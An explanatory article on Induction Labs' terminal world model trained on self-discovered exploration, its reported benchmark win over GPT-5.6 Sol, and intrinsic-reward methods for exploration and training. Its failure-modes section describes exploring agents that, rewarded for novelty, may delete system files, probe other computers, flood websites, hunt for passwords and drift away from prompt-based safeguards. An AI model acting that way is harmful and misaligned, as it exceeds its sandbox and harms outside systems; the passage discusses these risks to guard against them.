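# Induction Labs' terminal model trained on self-discovered experience, and its win over GPT-5.6 Sol

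## What Induction Labs did and what it found

Induction Labs is a small San Francisco company that builds AI models for operating computers. In an experiment there, David Li let a model choose what to explore in a terminal, the text interface where a user or program types commands and the computer prints the results. The experience it gathered became the training data for a terminal world model, which predicts what a terminal will show next, given its history and a command. The trained model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, on a benchmark whose items were kept out of the training data. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reported the result on 30 November 2026.

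AI companies normally depend on people to write the text from which a language model first learns, and later to record demonstrations, set tasks or grade answers. Li's experiment tested whether a model can produce useful training data by exploring alone. IBTimes UK reports that the method, which Li calls intrinsic discovery, produced up to five times more diverse terminal states and trained the model without human-supervised data "in that stage". The claim about human-supervised data covers only the stage in which the model learned from its own exploration, since a model that can type sensible commands has almost certainly learned from human writing earlier.

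### Predicting a terminal and acting in one

The contest between Li's model and Sol was most likely about predicting a terminal's output, rather than completing tasks such as repairing software or configuring a server. The label "terminal world model" suggests this, as does the benchmark's name, AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2. The name points to AgentWorldBench, a test released with *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate the environments in which other models work. This evidence is thin, and only a technical account from Induction Labs itself would settle the matter.

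A short command session makes the difference concrete. Suppose that someone wants a new folder called `a` and wants to check that it exists. A model that acts in the terminal has to come up with a suitable command, for instance `mkdir a; ls`. The first half creates the folder and the second half lists whatever the current folder contains. A world model has no such choice to make. It receives the command ready-made and has to work out what will appear on the screen, which depends on what was there before:

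| Current folder before the command | What the terminal prints after `mkdir a; ls` |
|---|---|
| Empty | `a` |
| Contains a file called `notes.txt` | `a` and `notes.txt` |
| Already contains a folder called `a` | An error message (the folder exists), then `a` |
| Empty, and the user has no permission to write there | An error message (permission denied), then nothing |

The command is the same in all four rows, so someone who knew what `mkdir` and `ls` do but had lost track of the folder's contents would still get the answer wrong most of the time. Small details of the command also matter. With `&&` in place of the semicolon, the computer runs `ls` only if `mkdir` succeeds, so the third row would end at the error message.

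In the instructions for its own terminal model, *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes the model as "a precise terminal state simulator". The model receives a snapshot of the machine at the start, optionally a record of what has happened since, the terminal's current state and the keystrokes the user has just entered. It must then produce the exact next state of the terminal after all the actions have run, so a rough description of the outcome ("the folder now exists") would not be enough.

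Acting and predicting draw on much of the same knowledge. A system administrator who types a command nearly always has some expectation of the output, and a model that picks commands well can presumably predict the output to some extent. But a model can be good at one and poor at the other. It can get a job done while predicting the output only roughly, because it can read the real output afterwards and correct its mistakes. It might also predict every line of a session correctly and still choose commands poorly, since prediction involves no goal or plan. Li's result is therefore direct evidence of how well a model has learned the behaviour of terminals, but not of whether it could do useful work in one.

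### The opponent: GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had presented Sol largely as a model that acts. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported that the company led its launch with a new best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark in which models choose commands and are scored on how many practical command-line jobs they finish. Li's model leads in prediction, but it did not beat that record, and Sol may still be far better at finishing jobs.

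Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which describes the models' capabilities and risks, introduced it on 26 June 2026 alongside Terra, a cheaper model, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave access to a small group of trusted partners. The general release followed in July, with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) dated 9 July. OpenAI treated all three models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, which requires extra safeguards under its internal risk policy. None reached the corresponding threshold for AI self-improvement.

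Li compared the terminal model with a strong general-purpose model at the top of its range, a more demanding comparison than Terra or Luna would have been. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's newest model. A week before the news about Li's experiment, the start-up Noeri published benchmark results comparing its own systems with GPT-6.2 Sol. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) counts that model, along with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, among "the models most teams deploy today". Noeri sells a competing product and has its own reasons for choosing which models to compare against, but the page does show that a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol was in use by 23 November. Li's result is therefore a win over a model that was at the frontier in the summer, and it doesn't show how the newer Sol would have done.

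### States, trajectories and rewards

The *state* of a terminal is everything about the terminal and its files at a given moment that affects what a command will do. It includes the current folder, the files and their contents, the user's permissions and any programs running in the background. Very little of this is visible on the screen. For example, the command `cd projects` moves the user into another folder and normally prints nothing, but it changes what the next `ls` will show. A model given only the last line of output would miss that change, so a terminal world model needs the history of the session as well as the latest command.

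An *agent* is a model that acts in an environment by issuing commands and reading the results. According to *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), terminal agents have become one of the main practical uses of large language models, typically for software engineering and system administration. The same paper contrasts their work with mathematical reasoning, where a model answers a question in a single turn. A terminal agent makes a long series of decisions, and each command can affect all the later ones, so deleting a file by mistake at the fifth step may cause the thirtieth to fail.

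A *trajectory* is the record of such a series, a sequence of actions and the outputs that followed them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* defines the term in nearly the same way, as a sequence of action-observation pairs, and describes two ways to obtain one. Developers can take the log of an agent at work and remove the agent's written reasoning, leaving only what it typed and the output it received. Or they can collect the pairs directly from raw logs of a person or program using the environment.

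With *a* for an action and *o* for the output that follows it, a trajectory looks like this:

*a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, *a*₃, *o*₃, …

An agent and a world model can both learn from the same line. The agent learns to predict each action from everything before it, so for *a*₃ it learns P(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂). The world model learns to predict each output from everything before it, so for *o*₃ it learns P(*o*₃ | *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, *a*₃).

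This small shift matters a lot in practice for an experiment like Li's, because the computer's output shows whether a prediction of *o*₃ was correct. Judging whether *a*₃ was a good action usually takes a person or a checking program, since the answer depends on what the agent was trying to achieve. A clumsy or pointless command is as valid a training example for prediction as a clever one, provided the model has not already seen many like it. Prediction is therefore a natural thing to learn for a model that explores without a task.

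*Reinforcement learning* makes a model more likely to take actions that lead to higher reward, a number that scores how well things went. Usually, a terminal agent tries a task many times and earns a reward when a program confirms that the task is complete, but the technique is more general. *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses it to train the world model itself, as the last of three stages, after further pretraining and a round of learning from examples. Separately, it trains an agent with the finished world model in place of a real terminal, so the agent types commands and the world model generates the replies. The paper distinguishes this from training the same agent in a live environment. Reward can also come from inside the learning process, for instance from how much a model improves or how new a situation is to it. Such an *intrinsic reward* requires neither a task nor a grader.

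All of these methods start from a *base model*, a pretrained model that is then trained further. Language models are pretrained on large amounts of text, which may well include manuals and copied terminal sessions. Any score after further training therefore reflects both what the base model could already do and what the new training added, and a comparison with a rival model such as Sol does not separate the two.

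### From screen recordings to self-chosen commands

Li's experiment is a change of direction for Induction Labs, which began with recorded human behaviour. Its founders had previously worked on reinforcement learning infrastructure and the Command models at Cohere, a developer of language models for businesses. They argued that existing models could write but could not reliably operate a computer, and that the remedy was data on how people use computers, on a scale comparable to the text of the internet. VCBacked's *Induction Labs* (2025) lists $500,000 of early funding, with the start-up accelerator Y Combinator as an investor. Li's position in the company is unclear.

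In August 2026, Induction Labs presented Photon-1, the main product of its original approach. Photon-1 learned to use computers from video. The company filtered an index of 2 billion publicly available videos down to about 2 million screen recordings and sampled these at one frame per second, which produced 575 million frames, or about 18 years of footage. The footage had no action labels, so a recording could show a menu opening but had no record of the mouse click that opened it.

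Predicting every pixel of the next frame would have taken a lot of computation, so Photon-1 works with a compressed version of the video, in which each frame becomes 960 tokens (units of data). Each token consists of eight numbers with five possible values each, which allows for 5⁸ or 390,625 different tokens. A whole frame fits into about 2.2 kilobytes. The encoder takes frames in pairs and describes the difference between them, which suits screen recordings because most of the picture stays the same from one second to the next. During pretraining, the model was trained only to predict the next tokens.

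Photon-1 has 106 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), of which about 5 billion are active at a time. Pretraining took roughly 30,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H200 chips. The model learned to issue actions only after pretraining, from fewer than 35,000 trajectories of computer use. When it operates a computer, it first predicts what the screen should look like next and then outputs the action that should produce that screen. A final round of reinforcement learning on virtual machines, with programs checking the outcomes, improved it further.

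Induction Labs reports that Photon-1 beat Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small models, on a test of computer use, with about a twenty-seventh of the pretraining computation. The test is internal and unreleased, and the computation figure for Google's model is Induction Labs' own estimate, so both parts of the claim need some caution. A result on billiards is perhaps more telling. The company trained Photon-1 and two comparison models on simulated billiard games, a subject absent from the screen recordings, and measured how far their predictions were from the true physics. Photon-1's average error was 0.47, compared with 1.15 for a language model and 1.44 for a model with Photon-1's architecture but no video pretraining. The difference between Photon-1 and the model without video pretraining suggests that practice in predicting one environment can help with predicting a very different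 one.

The terminal experiment keeps the emphasis on prediction but changes almost everything else. It uses text, whereas Photon-1 used images, and the two models' common origin doesn't mean that one was developed from the other. More importantly, the model generates its own experience by exploring, instead of learning from recordings of people. Screen recordings show what somebody thought worth filming, so they favour the usual steps carried out successfully. An exploring model can try a command with the wrong options, or delete a folder and then try to enter it, and keep the terminal's response. Exploration also removes the problem of missing labels, because the model issues the commands itself and the log shows each output next to the action that caused it.

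Other researchers who want to train models to use terminals without human recordings usually generate large numbers of artificial tasks. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* describes this work as mainly an effort to widen the range of tasks, subject areas and skills, and cites earlier projects in which reinforcement learning on such tasks substantially improved agents. Each task still specifies in advance what the agent should attempt, whereas Li's model had to decide that for itself.

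A model that explores freely needs to reach diverse states to learn much. If it typed `ls` ten thousand times in the same folder, it would produce ten thousand correct training examples and learn almost nothing from most of them. But diversity alone may not be enough. RIVER, the training method in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, used fewer than 30% of the environments in an existing collection, TMax, and still produced agents that learned more efficiently and handled unfamiliar tasks better. Those agents were learning to complete tasks, so the finding may not apply to a model learning to predict, but it suggests that a model exploring on its own should look for states that are worth learning from as well as new.

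## Getting a model to choose what to explore

A model exploring a terminal without a task needs a way to choose between commands. An intrinsic reward provides this, and training then favours whatever behaviour earns the reward. The choice of reward therefore largely determines what ends up in the training data. With a bad reward, a model can print random numbers for days while its statistics look excellent.

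### The exploration loop

Developers set up a *sandbox*, an isolated computer (usually virtual) where mistakes cannot affect anything outside. The model gets an empty command line and no goal. It types a command, reads the output and types another, perhaps fifty times, and the log of the session becomes a trajectory. A program computes the intrinsic reward for each step. Reinforcement learning then makes the better-rewarded commands more likely, and the sandbox is reset before the next session.

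In symbols, training looks for the explorer settings θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T]

where *r*ₜ is the intrinsic reward for step *t*, T is the number of commands in a session, and E is the average over the sessions an explorer with those settings would produce. A common way to do this is to compare sessions with each other. Suppose that four sessions start from the same state and earn 40, 10, 10 and 0. The average is 15, so training makes the commands in the 40-point session more likely, with a weight of 25, and those in the other sessions less likely, with weights of 5, 5 and 15.

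An intrinsic reward shrinks as the model learns, whereas a task reward normally stays the same throughout training. Unpacking an archive file may earn a large reward the first time but should earn almost none the hundredth time. Training therefore usually alternates between exploring and learning. The model explores for a while, the predictor trains on the new trajectories, and the improved predictor determines the rewards for the next round.

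A pretrained language model has a large head start in exploring a terminal. Random typing nearly always ends in "command not found", whereas a language model has already learned that `git init` creates a repository and that a repository makes dozens of other commands possible. Current models also seem to have some skill at discovery. In *Import AI 469*, Clark (2026) describes DiG-bench, a set of 70 games, each a miniature world with its own unwritten laws, and credits Anthropic's model Fable with some creative intuition in working them out. The head start probably also has a drawback, because without a reward for doing something else, a language model is likely to type the sort of session that appears in tutorials, which it can already predict.

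### Li's version

IBTimes UK describes the winner over GPT-5.6 Sol as "a model trained on experience it discovered for itself". Taken literally, this means one model did both the exploring and the learning. But IBTimes UK may be using the word "model" loosely, and many research systems use separate models for the two jobs. The article's keywords include reinforcement learning, which fits the loop above, although a language model can also explore quite well without being trained to.

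It is unclear what the intrinsic discovery method rewards, which terminal environment the model explored and under what limits, and what Li compared the method with to get "up to five times more diverse states". These details matter because the established methods differ sharply in what they collect.

### Rewarding surprise, and the random-output trap

The oldest idea is to reward prediction error. The predictor assigns a probability to every possible output, and the explorer earns more when the real output was one the predictor thought unlikely:

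*r*ₜ = −log₂ P(*o*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is the history of the session, *a*ₜ is the command and *o*ₜ is the output. An output that the predictor gave a probability of 1 earns nothing, one with a probability of 1/2 earns 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 earns 10 bits. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) used a reward of this kind to train an agent to play Super Mario Bros with no score or other outside reward. The agent made significant progress through the first level, and what it learned there helped it explore later levels much faster than an agent starting from scratch.

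The weakness appears as soon as something in the environment is truly random. The command `head -c 16 /dev/urandom | xxd -p` prints 16 random bytes as a string of 32 digits and letters. Each byte carries 8 bits of randomness, so the string costs 16 × 8 = 128 bits of error, and no amount of training will bring the average below that. Compare this with `git rebase`, which replays a series of changes to a project on top of a different version of it. The output is hard to predict at first, since it depends on whether the changes conflict, but it follows rules that a model can learn. In an invented but plausible case, the error on such commands might fall from 60 bits to 35 and then 20 over three rounds of training:

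| Round | Error, random bytes | Error, `git rebase` | Progress, random bytes | Progress, `git rebase` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 60 | – | – |
| 2 | 128 | 35 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 128 | 20 | 0 | 15 |

Left alone, a model that seeks error will keep choosing the random bytes forever, and its preference for them will grow as it gets better at `git rebase`. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*, after an agent that keeps watching a screen of static. Terminals produce plenty of unpredictable output in normal use, including timestamps, process numbers, download speeds and temporary file names, so ordinary commands can cause the same problem.

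Rewarding *learning progress* avoids it in principle. The reward is the fall in error between an older and a newer version of the predictor:

*r*ₜ = log₂ P_new(*o*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − log₂ P_old(*o*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

In the example, the explorer gets a reward of 25 and then 15 for `git rebase`, and nothing in either round for the random bytes. Once the error on `git rebase` stops falling, the reward for it drops to zero, and the explorer has a reason to move on.

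Progress is harder to measure than error because it is a difference between two noisy numbers, often a small one, and requires a round of training between the two measurements. Large networks can also memorise their training data. If the new predictor is scored on a string of random bytes it has trained on, its error may fall only because it memorised that string, which will look like learning. A fairer test uses fresh output from the same command.

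Another way out is to train several predictors and reward the explorer where they disagree. If *f*₁ to *f*_K are the predictions of K versions trained with small differences, the reward is their variance:

*r*ₜ = Var(*f*₁(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ), …, *f*_K(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ))

An explorer can choose commands by how much several predictors disagree about what comes next. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five predictors. Predictors continue to disagree about a half-learned command, but with random bytes they eventually agree that every digit is equally likely, so the disagreement vanishes even though the prediction error remains. Unlike prediction error and learning progress, disagreement can be measured without real output, so the explorer can score a command before running it and use its limited session on the most promising one.

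### WorldLLM: an upset for learning progress

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) compared learning progress with prediction error in a text environment and found that prediction error did better, the opposite of what this reasoning implies.

Their environment, Playground-Text, is a small game in which the player's actions and the game's responses are English sentences. Releasing water onto a seed grows a plant. A baby pig or cow needs one grown plant to become an adult, and a baby elephant or giraffe needs two. The game has no score or assigned task, so the only aim is to learn to predict what each action will change.

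The system has three parts. A small language model, Phi-3-mini, predicts the next change. A second copy of Phi-3-mini writes hypotheses about the game's rules in ordinary language, which are added to the predictor's prompt. A small neural network chooses the actions and learns by reinforcement learning. The language models' weights stay fixed, so any improvement in prediction comes from better hypotheses, which depend on the experience the action-choosing network collects.

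Levy and colleagues ran the system for 400 rounds, with eight repetitions for each type of explorer. In every round, the hypothesis writer received 150 *transitions* (a situation, an action and the resulting change) and made five attempts to improve its rules. Revised rules replaced the old ones if they made the observed changes more probable, and occasionally even if they didn't, which helps the search escape dead ends. The scores come from 168 test transitions. A score of 0 means the hypotheses didn't improve predictions across the whole run, 1 is the ideal, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

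| Explorer | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a big animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Rewarded for learning progress | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Rewarded for progress, averaged by type of event | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Scripted to match the test's mix of events | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The explorer that sought error covered the whole range of events in the game. The one that sought progress did worse than random actions because it mostly collected simple moves from one object to another, so the hypotheses explained little beyond those moves.

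Part of the reason is that the game's rare and complicated events also have the longest and least predictable descriptions, as Levy and colleagues point out. Seeking out prediction error therefore happens to lead the model to the events worth exploring. They do not expect this to hold in more complex environments. It probably fails in a terminal, where a screenful of process numbers can be harder to predict than an instructive error message.

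The problem with learning progress seems to be mostly in measuring it. The averaged version in the table beat random actions by keeping a running estimate of progress for each of six types of event, with nine-tenths of the weight on the past. People had to define those six types by hand. In a terminal, grouping commands by program name would be an obvious substitute, so the method may be more practical there than the result suggests.

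The researchers also used the error-seeker's transitions to train Phi-3-mini's weights directly, which is closer to what Li did. After training, the model's top three candidates always included the right answer, for every type of event. With written hypotheses instead of training, the right answer was in the top three 74% of the time for plants, 29% for big animals and 2% for small ones.

Then they changed the game's wording, so that "You are standing on the water" became "The water is beneath you". The trained model's success fell to 7% for plants, 21% for small animals and 67% for big ones, while the hypotheses produced no correct answers for any of the three. An explorer can therefore cover an environment thoroughly and still leave the learner with knowledge tied to that environment's wording. Similarly, a terminal model could learn one version of Linux, with one set of installed programs,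 and do poorly on another.

### Rewarding new states, and going back to old ones

A reward can also ignore prediction altogether and look only at where the explorer has been. In the simplest form, a program counts the visits N(*s*) to each state *s* and pays

*r* = 1/√N(*s*)

so the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Exact counts are not much use in a terminal, where the clock alone ensures that no two states are identical. Many methods instead turn each state into a list of numbers and reward its distance from the most similar states seen so far.

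Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, give the goal behind such methods a precise form: find the behaviour that maximises the *entropy* of the states visited in the long run. If *p*(*s*) is the share of time spent in state *s*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*)

An explorer that splits its time equally among four folders has an entropy of 2 bits. One that spends 97% of its time in one folder and 1% in each of the other three has an entropy of 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy, H, gives the effective number of states, which is 4 for the first explorer and about 1.2 for the second, even though both visited four folders.

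A model that seeks novelty can still fall into the random-output trap. If it keeps rewriting a file with random bytes, it will reach a new state each time unless the comparison treats all random files as alike.

Reaching a new state is often harder than recognising one. Suppose a model has used a dozen correct commands to get a repository into the middle of a conflicted merge. If its next session starts from an empty folder, it will probably not reach that state again. *Go-Explore*, a family of algorithms that achieved superhuman scores on some very difficult Atari games, keeps an archive of interesting states. It picks one, returns to it directly, explores briefly from there, and adds anything new to the archive. This prevents the model from losing track of promising states or straying on the way back to them. The method suits terminals well because a virtual machine can save and restore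 a snapshot of its files and memory, although connections to other computers may not survive.

The original Go-Explore used hand-written rules to decide which states were worth keeping, such as whether the player had entered a new room or found more keys. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) gave those decisions to a language model, mainly GPT-4. The model selects the most promising state from the archive, chooses the actions to try from there, and judges whether each result is "interestingly new". The researchers also show it the actions it has already tried from that state.

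They tested the method on puzzles and text games. In Coin Collector, a search through a maze of rooms, it succeeded in 88% of runs, while four other approaches, including two well-known designs for language-model agents, never succeeded at all. In a cooking game it reached 92%, compared with 56% for the best alternative. Lu and colleagues then replaced individual decisions in the cooking game with crude rules:

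| Version | Success in the cooking game |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92% |
| Random choice of state to return to | 76% |
| No record of actions already tried | 72% |
| Every state kept in the archive | 64% |
| Random actions | 0% |

A language model's common sense about what to type evidently matters most, but filtering the archive helps too. Without the filter, the archive grew to about eight times its normal size in another of their environments, a grid of rooms and objects. That growth would have looked like a great success if judged by a raw count.

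These games all had goals, and the prompt defined an interesting state partly by its relevance to the task. Li's explorer had no task, so it would have needed another way to judge what was interesting. The method shows that a language model can explore systematically without being trained for it, by choosing among saved states. The claim that Li's model chose what to explore could mean that it worked this way.

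### Which rewards build good predictors

Li wanted to train a predictor, and success at a game is only an indirect measure of exploration for that purpose. In a November 2026 study, Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards by the world models that resulted. The reward could influence a world model only through the experience the explorer collected, so differences between the models reflect the quality of that data.

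The rewards fall into three families. *Curiosity* rewards depend on error, uncertainty or progress in prediction. *Entropy* rewards favour rarely visited states. *Competency* rewards favour control, meaning the ability to bring about clearly different outcomes on purpose. A standard measure of control is *empowerment*, the largest amount of information that the choice of action can carry about the state that follows:

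E(*s*) = max I(A; S′ | *s*)

where A is the action, S′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If a user can reliably produce eight distinguishable results, the empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. It is low in a folder where the user has no permission to write, since most commands there fail in much the same way. Printing random bytes adds almost nothing, because the user has no say in which bytes appear.

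Keller and colleagues let agents explore for a million steps in simulations of moving bodies and for five million in Craftax, a game of gathering resources and crafting tools. They then trained controllers for specific tasks inside each world model's predictions, with no practice in the real environment. On the 25 body-control tasks, many of the rewards led to scores as high as those of an agent trained on the task from the start. In Craftax, the best reward led to only 51% of such an agent's score, and many of the entropy and competency methods did not help.

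Curiosity was the strongest family overall, though no single reward was best in every setting. Simple versions often did as well as elaborate ones. Averaged over nine settings, plain prediction error gave a gain of 17.7%, compared with 12.8% for a refined version that focuses on the features most useful for telling which action the agent took. Disagreement among five predictors gave 19.8%. Two entropy methods both reward distance from the most similar past states, but a variant of APT lost 1.7% while Proto-RL gained 25.8%. They differ in how they represent states and how they sample the features they compare, so such details can matter a lot even within one family.

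Craftax is the most like a terminal of these environments. Its actions are abstract, and later achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent must find stone before it can make a stone pickaxe. The most successful reward in Craftax was Never Give Up, which multiplies how different a state is from others in the same session by how unfamiliar it is across the agent's whole history. After 500,000 steps of practice, an agent that started from the resulting world model scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. In a terminal, a similar reward would discourage a model from listing the same folder twice in one session and from starting every session with the same routine.

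These agents learned from images or joint positions rather than text, and none of them was a language model. A model that already knows thousands of commands may need a different incentive to explore than an agent that starts out knowing nothing.

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in Crafter, the game on which Craftax is based. It measured the diversity of the states visited, the novelty of the events observed and the player's empowerment. All three rose with exploration progress in both children and adults. Across people and agents, diversity climbed quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept growing. If the same holds in terminals, diversity will be most informative early in a run and may miss much of what a model learns later.

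### What "five times more diverse" could mean

Li's fivefold result is a ratio between two counts of states, so it depends heavily on how states are counted. For example, two exploration runs of 1,000 commands each might produce 950 and 990 distinct outputs, which makes the second run 1.04 times as diverse. But the first run may have listed the same few folders repeatedly, with a different time on the screen each time. If removing timestamps and file paths leaves 100 distinct outputs in the first run and 500 in the second, the ratio becomes 5.

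The cleaned-up count is probably more meaningful here, but cleaning can remove too much. If every path is removed, moving into a new folder may no longer count as a change. Outputs also don't fully reveal the state, because silent commands such as `cd` and `chmod` (which changes a file's permissions) look the same in the log. Comparing snapshots of the whole file system would show the difference, but it would also count every new line in a log file as a new state.

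The baseline matters just as much. Reaching five times as many states as random typing would be a modest achievement, since random typing mostly produces one error message, but reaching five times as many as a strong language model told to explore as widely as possible would be impressive. The runs also need the same number of commands, or the longer one has an unfair advantage. "Up to" normally refers to the best of several comparisons, so "up to five times" could describe a set of ratios such as 1.5, 2 and 5.

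Variety in what a model types is different from variety in how the terminal responds. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from November, argues that much recent work confuses the two. Some methods give a language model a "curiosity" bonus when its text is unusual by its own standards. This broadens the search, but the bonus isn't directly tied to how the environment responds. In a terminal, a model could invent a thousand strange command names and get "command not found" for each one.

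Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent "curious" only if it predicts how the environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions for what it expects to learn, and retains the improvement after the original observations have left its working memory. Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to decide for itself what to investigate. They consider WorldLLM to meet the first four conditions but not the last, because people specified the space of hypotheses in advance.

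They also propose a behavioural test for each of the four basic conditions, and Induction Labs could run all of them on its model:

- Ask the agent to predict the result of a command before it runs, and score the prediction against the real output.
- Give one copy of the agent a fixed set of observations and withhold them from another, then check whether the first copy's error on unseen commands falls further.
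- Offer commands of similar practical value and see whether the agent prefers the more informative one. The preference should disappear when the intrinsic reward is switched off.
- Clear the agent's recent history but keep whatever it has stored, and check that its predictions are still accurate. They should get worse once the stored material goes as well.

Li's model would presumably pass the prediction test, given what it was built to do. The preference test is the most revealing for intrinsic discovery because it would distinguish a model that looks for informative commands from one that merely types varied ones.

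The definition Amayuelas and colleagues use requires the predictions to improve during an episode, while the agent is still choosing its actions. They point out that ordinary reinforcement learning updates a model only between episodes, so a system that explores all day and trains overnight would not meet it. Such a system could still produce excellent training data, so this objection is more about the word than the value of Li's method.

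A finding they cite from Elmoznino and colleagues is more worrying for terminals. That team rewarded an explorer for the learning progress of a model whose weights were fixed and which learned only from the text in its context. This worked only when the explorer's actions left the environment unchanged, and nearly every interesting terminal command changes it.

### How exploration goes wrong

Random output shows up in the logs as reward that never declines. When exploration is working well, the reward from a command falls over hundreds of runs. If a large share of the total reward still comes from old commands whose error stays constant, the model has probably found a source of noise. Plotting error by program name makes this fairly easy to see.

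Trivial variation is harder to catch because it inflates the statistics that developers are most likely to watch. A model that creates folders called `a1`, `a2`, `a3` reaches a new state with every command but learns nothing after the first few. The raw count of states keeps rising while the cleaned-up count stays flat. Compressing the log is another quick check, since a log full of near-copies shrinks to a small fraction of its original size.

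Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's behaviour to a few habits. If one routine gets slightly more reward than the rest, training makes it more common, and the model eventually tries the alternatives too rarely to get any reward from them. The progress-seeking explorer in *WorldLLM* had a similar problem and kept making simple moves. Typical signs are sessions that all open with the same commands and a fall in the entropy of program names. Starting sessions from varied saved states, as Go-Explore does, makes this narrowing less likely. A model can also get stuck when it opens a text editor or starts a program that waits for input. The log then contains long stretches of blank or unchanged output, and a time limit on each command usually solves the problem.

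The reward may also encourage the model to do damage. Deleting a system folder or filling the disk produces unfamiliar error messages, which score well under almost any of these rewards. Inside a sandbox this is harmless and even useful, since a terminal predictor should be able to predict how a broken machine responds. With a network connection, the same incentive could lead the model to probe other computers or flood a website with requests because the replies are new. Warning signs include blocked outgoing connections, attempts to read passwords or keys, and sudden jumps in the host machine's use of memory or disk.

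Lu and colleagues suggest that careful prompts could steer an exploring model away from unsafe behaviour. Prompts seem a weak safeguard during training, because optimising for reward may gradually lead the model to ignore them. Cutting off the network, keeping real credentials out of the sandbox and capping its resources are more dependable, but these limits also restrict what the model can discover. Without a network, `git clone` and `curl` (which copy projects and web pages from other machines) mostly return connection errors, and a predictor trained on that experience will predict failure everywhere.

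## Training a model to predict what a terminal will do

An exploration log needs very little preparation for training. Each command becomes a training example. The input is the session history up to and including that command, and the target is the terminal's next output. A session of fifty commands yields up to fifty examples.

### One prediction, worked by hand

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token of the output, given the history, the command and the output so far. The *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce, is high when the real tokens had low probabilities:

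L(θ) = −Σₜ Σᵢ log₂ P_θ(*o*ₜ,ᵢ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ,₁, …, *o*ₜ,ᵢ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *h*ₜ for the history before command *a*ₜ, and *o*ₜ,ᵢ for the *i*-th token of the output that followed. The sum covers only output tokens, so the model reads the commands but does not learn to produce them. For a single output, the inner sum is the same prediction error that a curiosity reward encourages an explorer to find.

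Suppose that a session includes these steps:

| Step | Command | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | `echo "port=8080" > app.conf` | nothing |
| 4 | `cat app.conf` | `port=8080` |
| 7 | `sed -i 's/8080/9090/' app.conf` | nothing |
| 8–39 | 32 commands that don't touch the file | various |
| 40 | `cat app.conf` | `port=9090` |

The terminal last showed the file's contents at step 4, and the change at step 7 printed nothing, so a model that copies the most recent display will answer `port=8080`. To predict step 40 correctly, a model has to work out what `sed` did to the file and use that result 33 steps later.

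Early in training, the model's probabilities for the correct output might look like this:

| Correct token | Probability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| `port` | 0.93 | 0.1 |
| `=` | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| `9090` | 0.125 | 3.0 |

Almost all of the 3.1 bits come from the token `9090`. If the model gave `8080` a probability of 0.8, training raises the score of `9090` in proportion to 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 and lowers the score of `8080` in proportion to 0.8. If many such examples raised the probability of `9090` to 0.5, the loss on this output would fall to 1.1 bits.

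Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, separates the underlying state of an environment from the partial view of it that an agent receives. Applied to a terminal, this means that an ideal prediction averages over all the states that the history leaves possible:

P(*o*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = Σₛ P(*s* | *h*ₜ) × P(*o*ₜ | *s*, *a*ₜ)

The factor on the right represents knowledge of what commands do, and the one before it represents bookkeeping. In the example, `cat` is a very simple command, so nearly all the difficulty is in the bookkeeping.

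A model can't work out the contents of a file that existed before the session began just by keeping track of what has happened since. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reduces this problem by providing a starting snapshot that lists details such as the installed packages, free disk space and current folder. The model also has to account for the passage of time. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a user starts downloading a project with `git clone` and then types nothing for three seconds, and the correct output is the progress of the download.

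A model can learn to predict a compressed version of the output instead of the exact output, as Photon-1 does with the screen. But when Keller and colleagues compared three training targets for world models, curiosity rewards worked best overall with the target that reconstructs the full observation.

### Induction Labs' training stage

Li's model went through some version of this process, using sessions from its own exploration. It is unclear which base model Li started from, how large it was, how much exploration data and computation the training used, and whether the training was supervised or used reinforcement learning.

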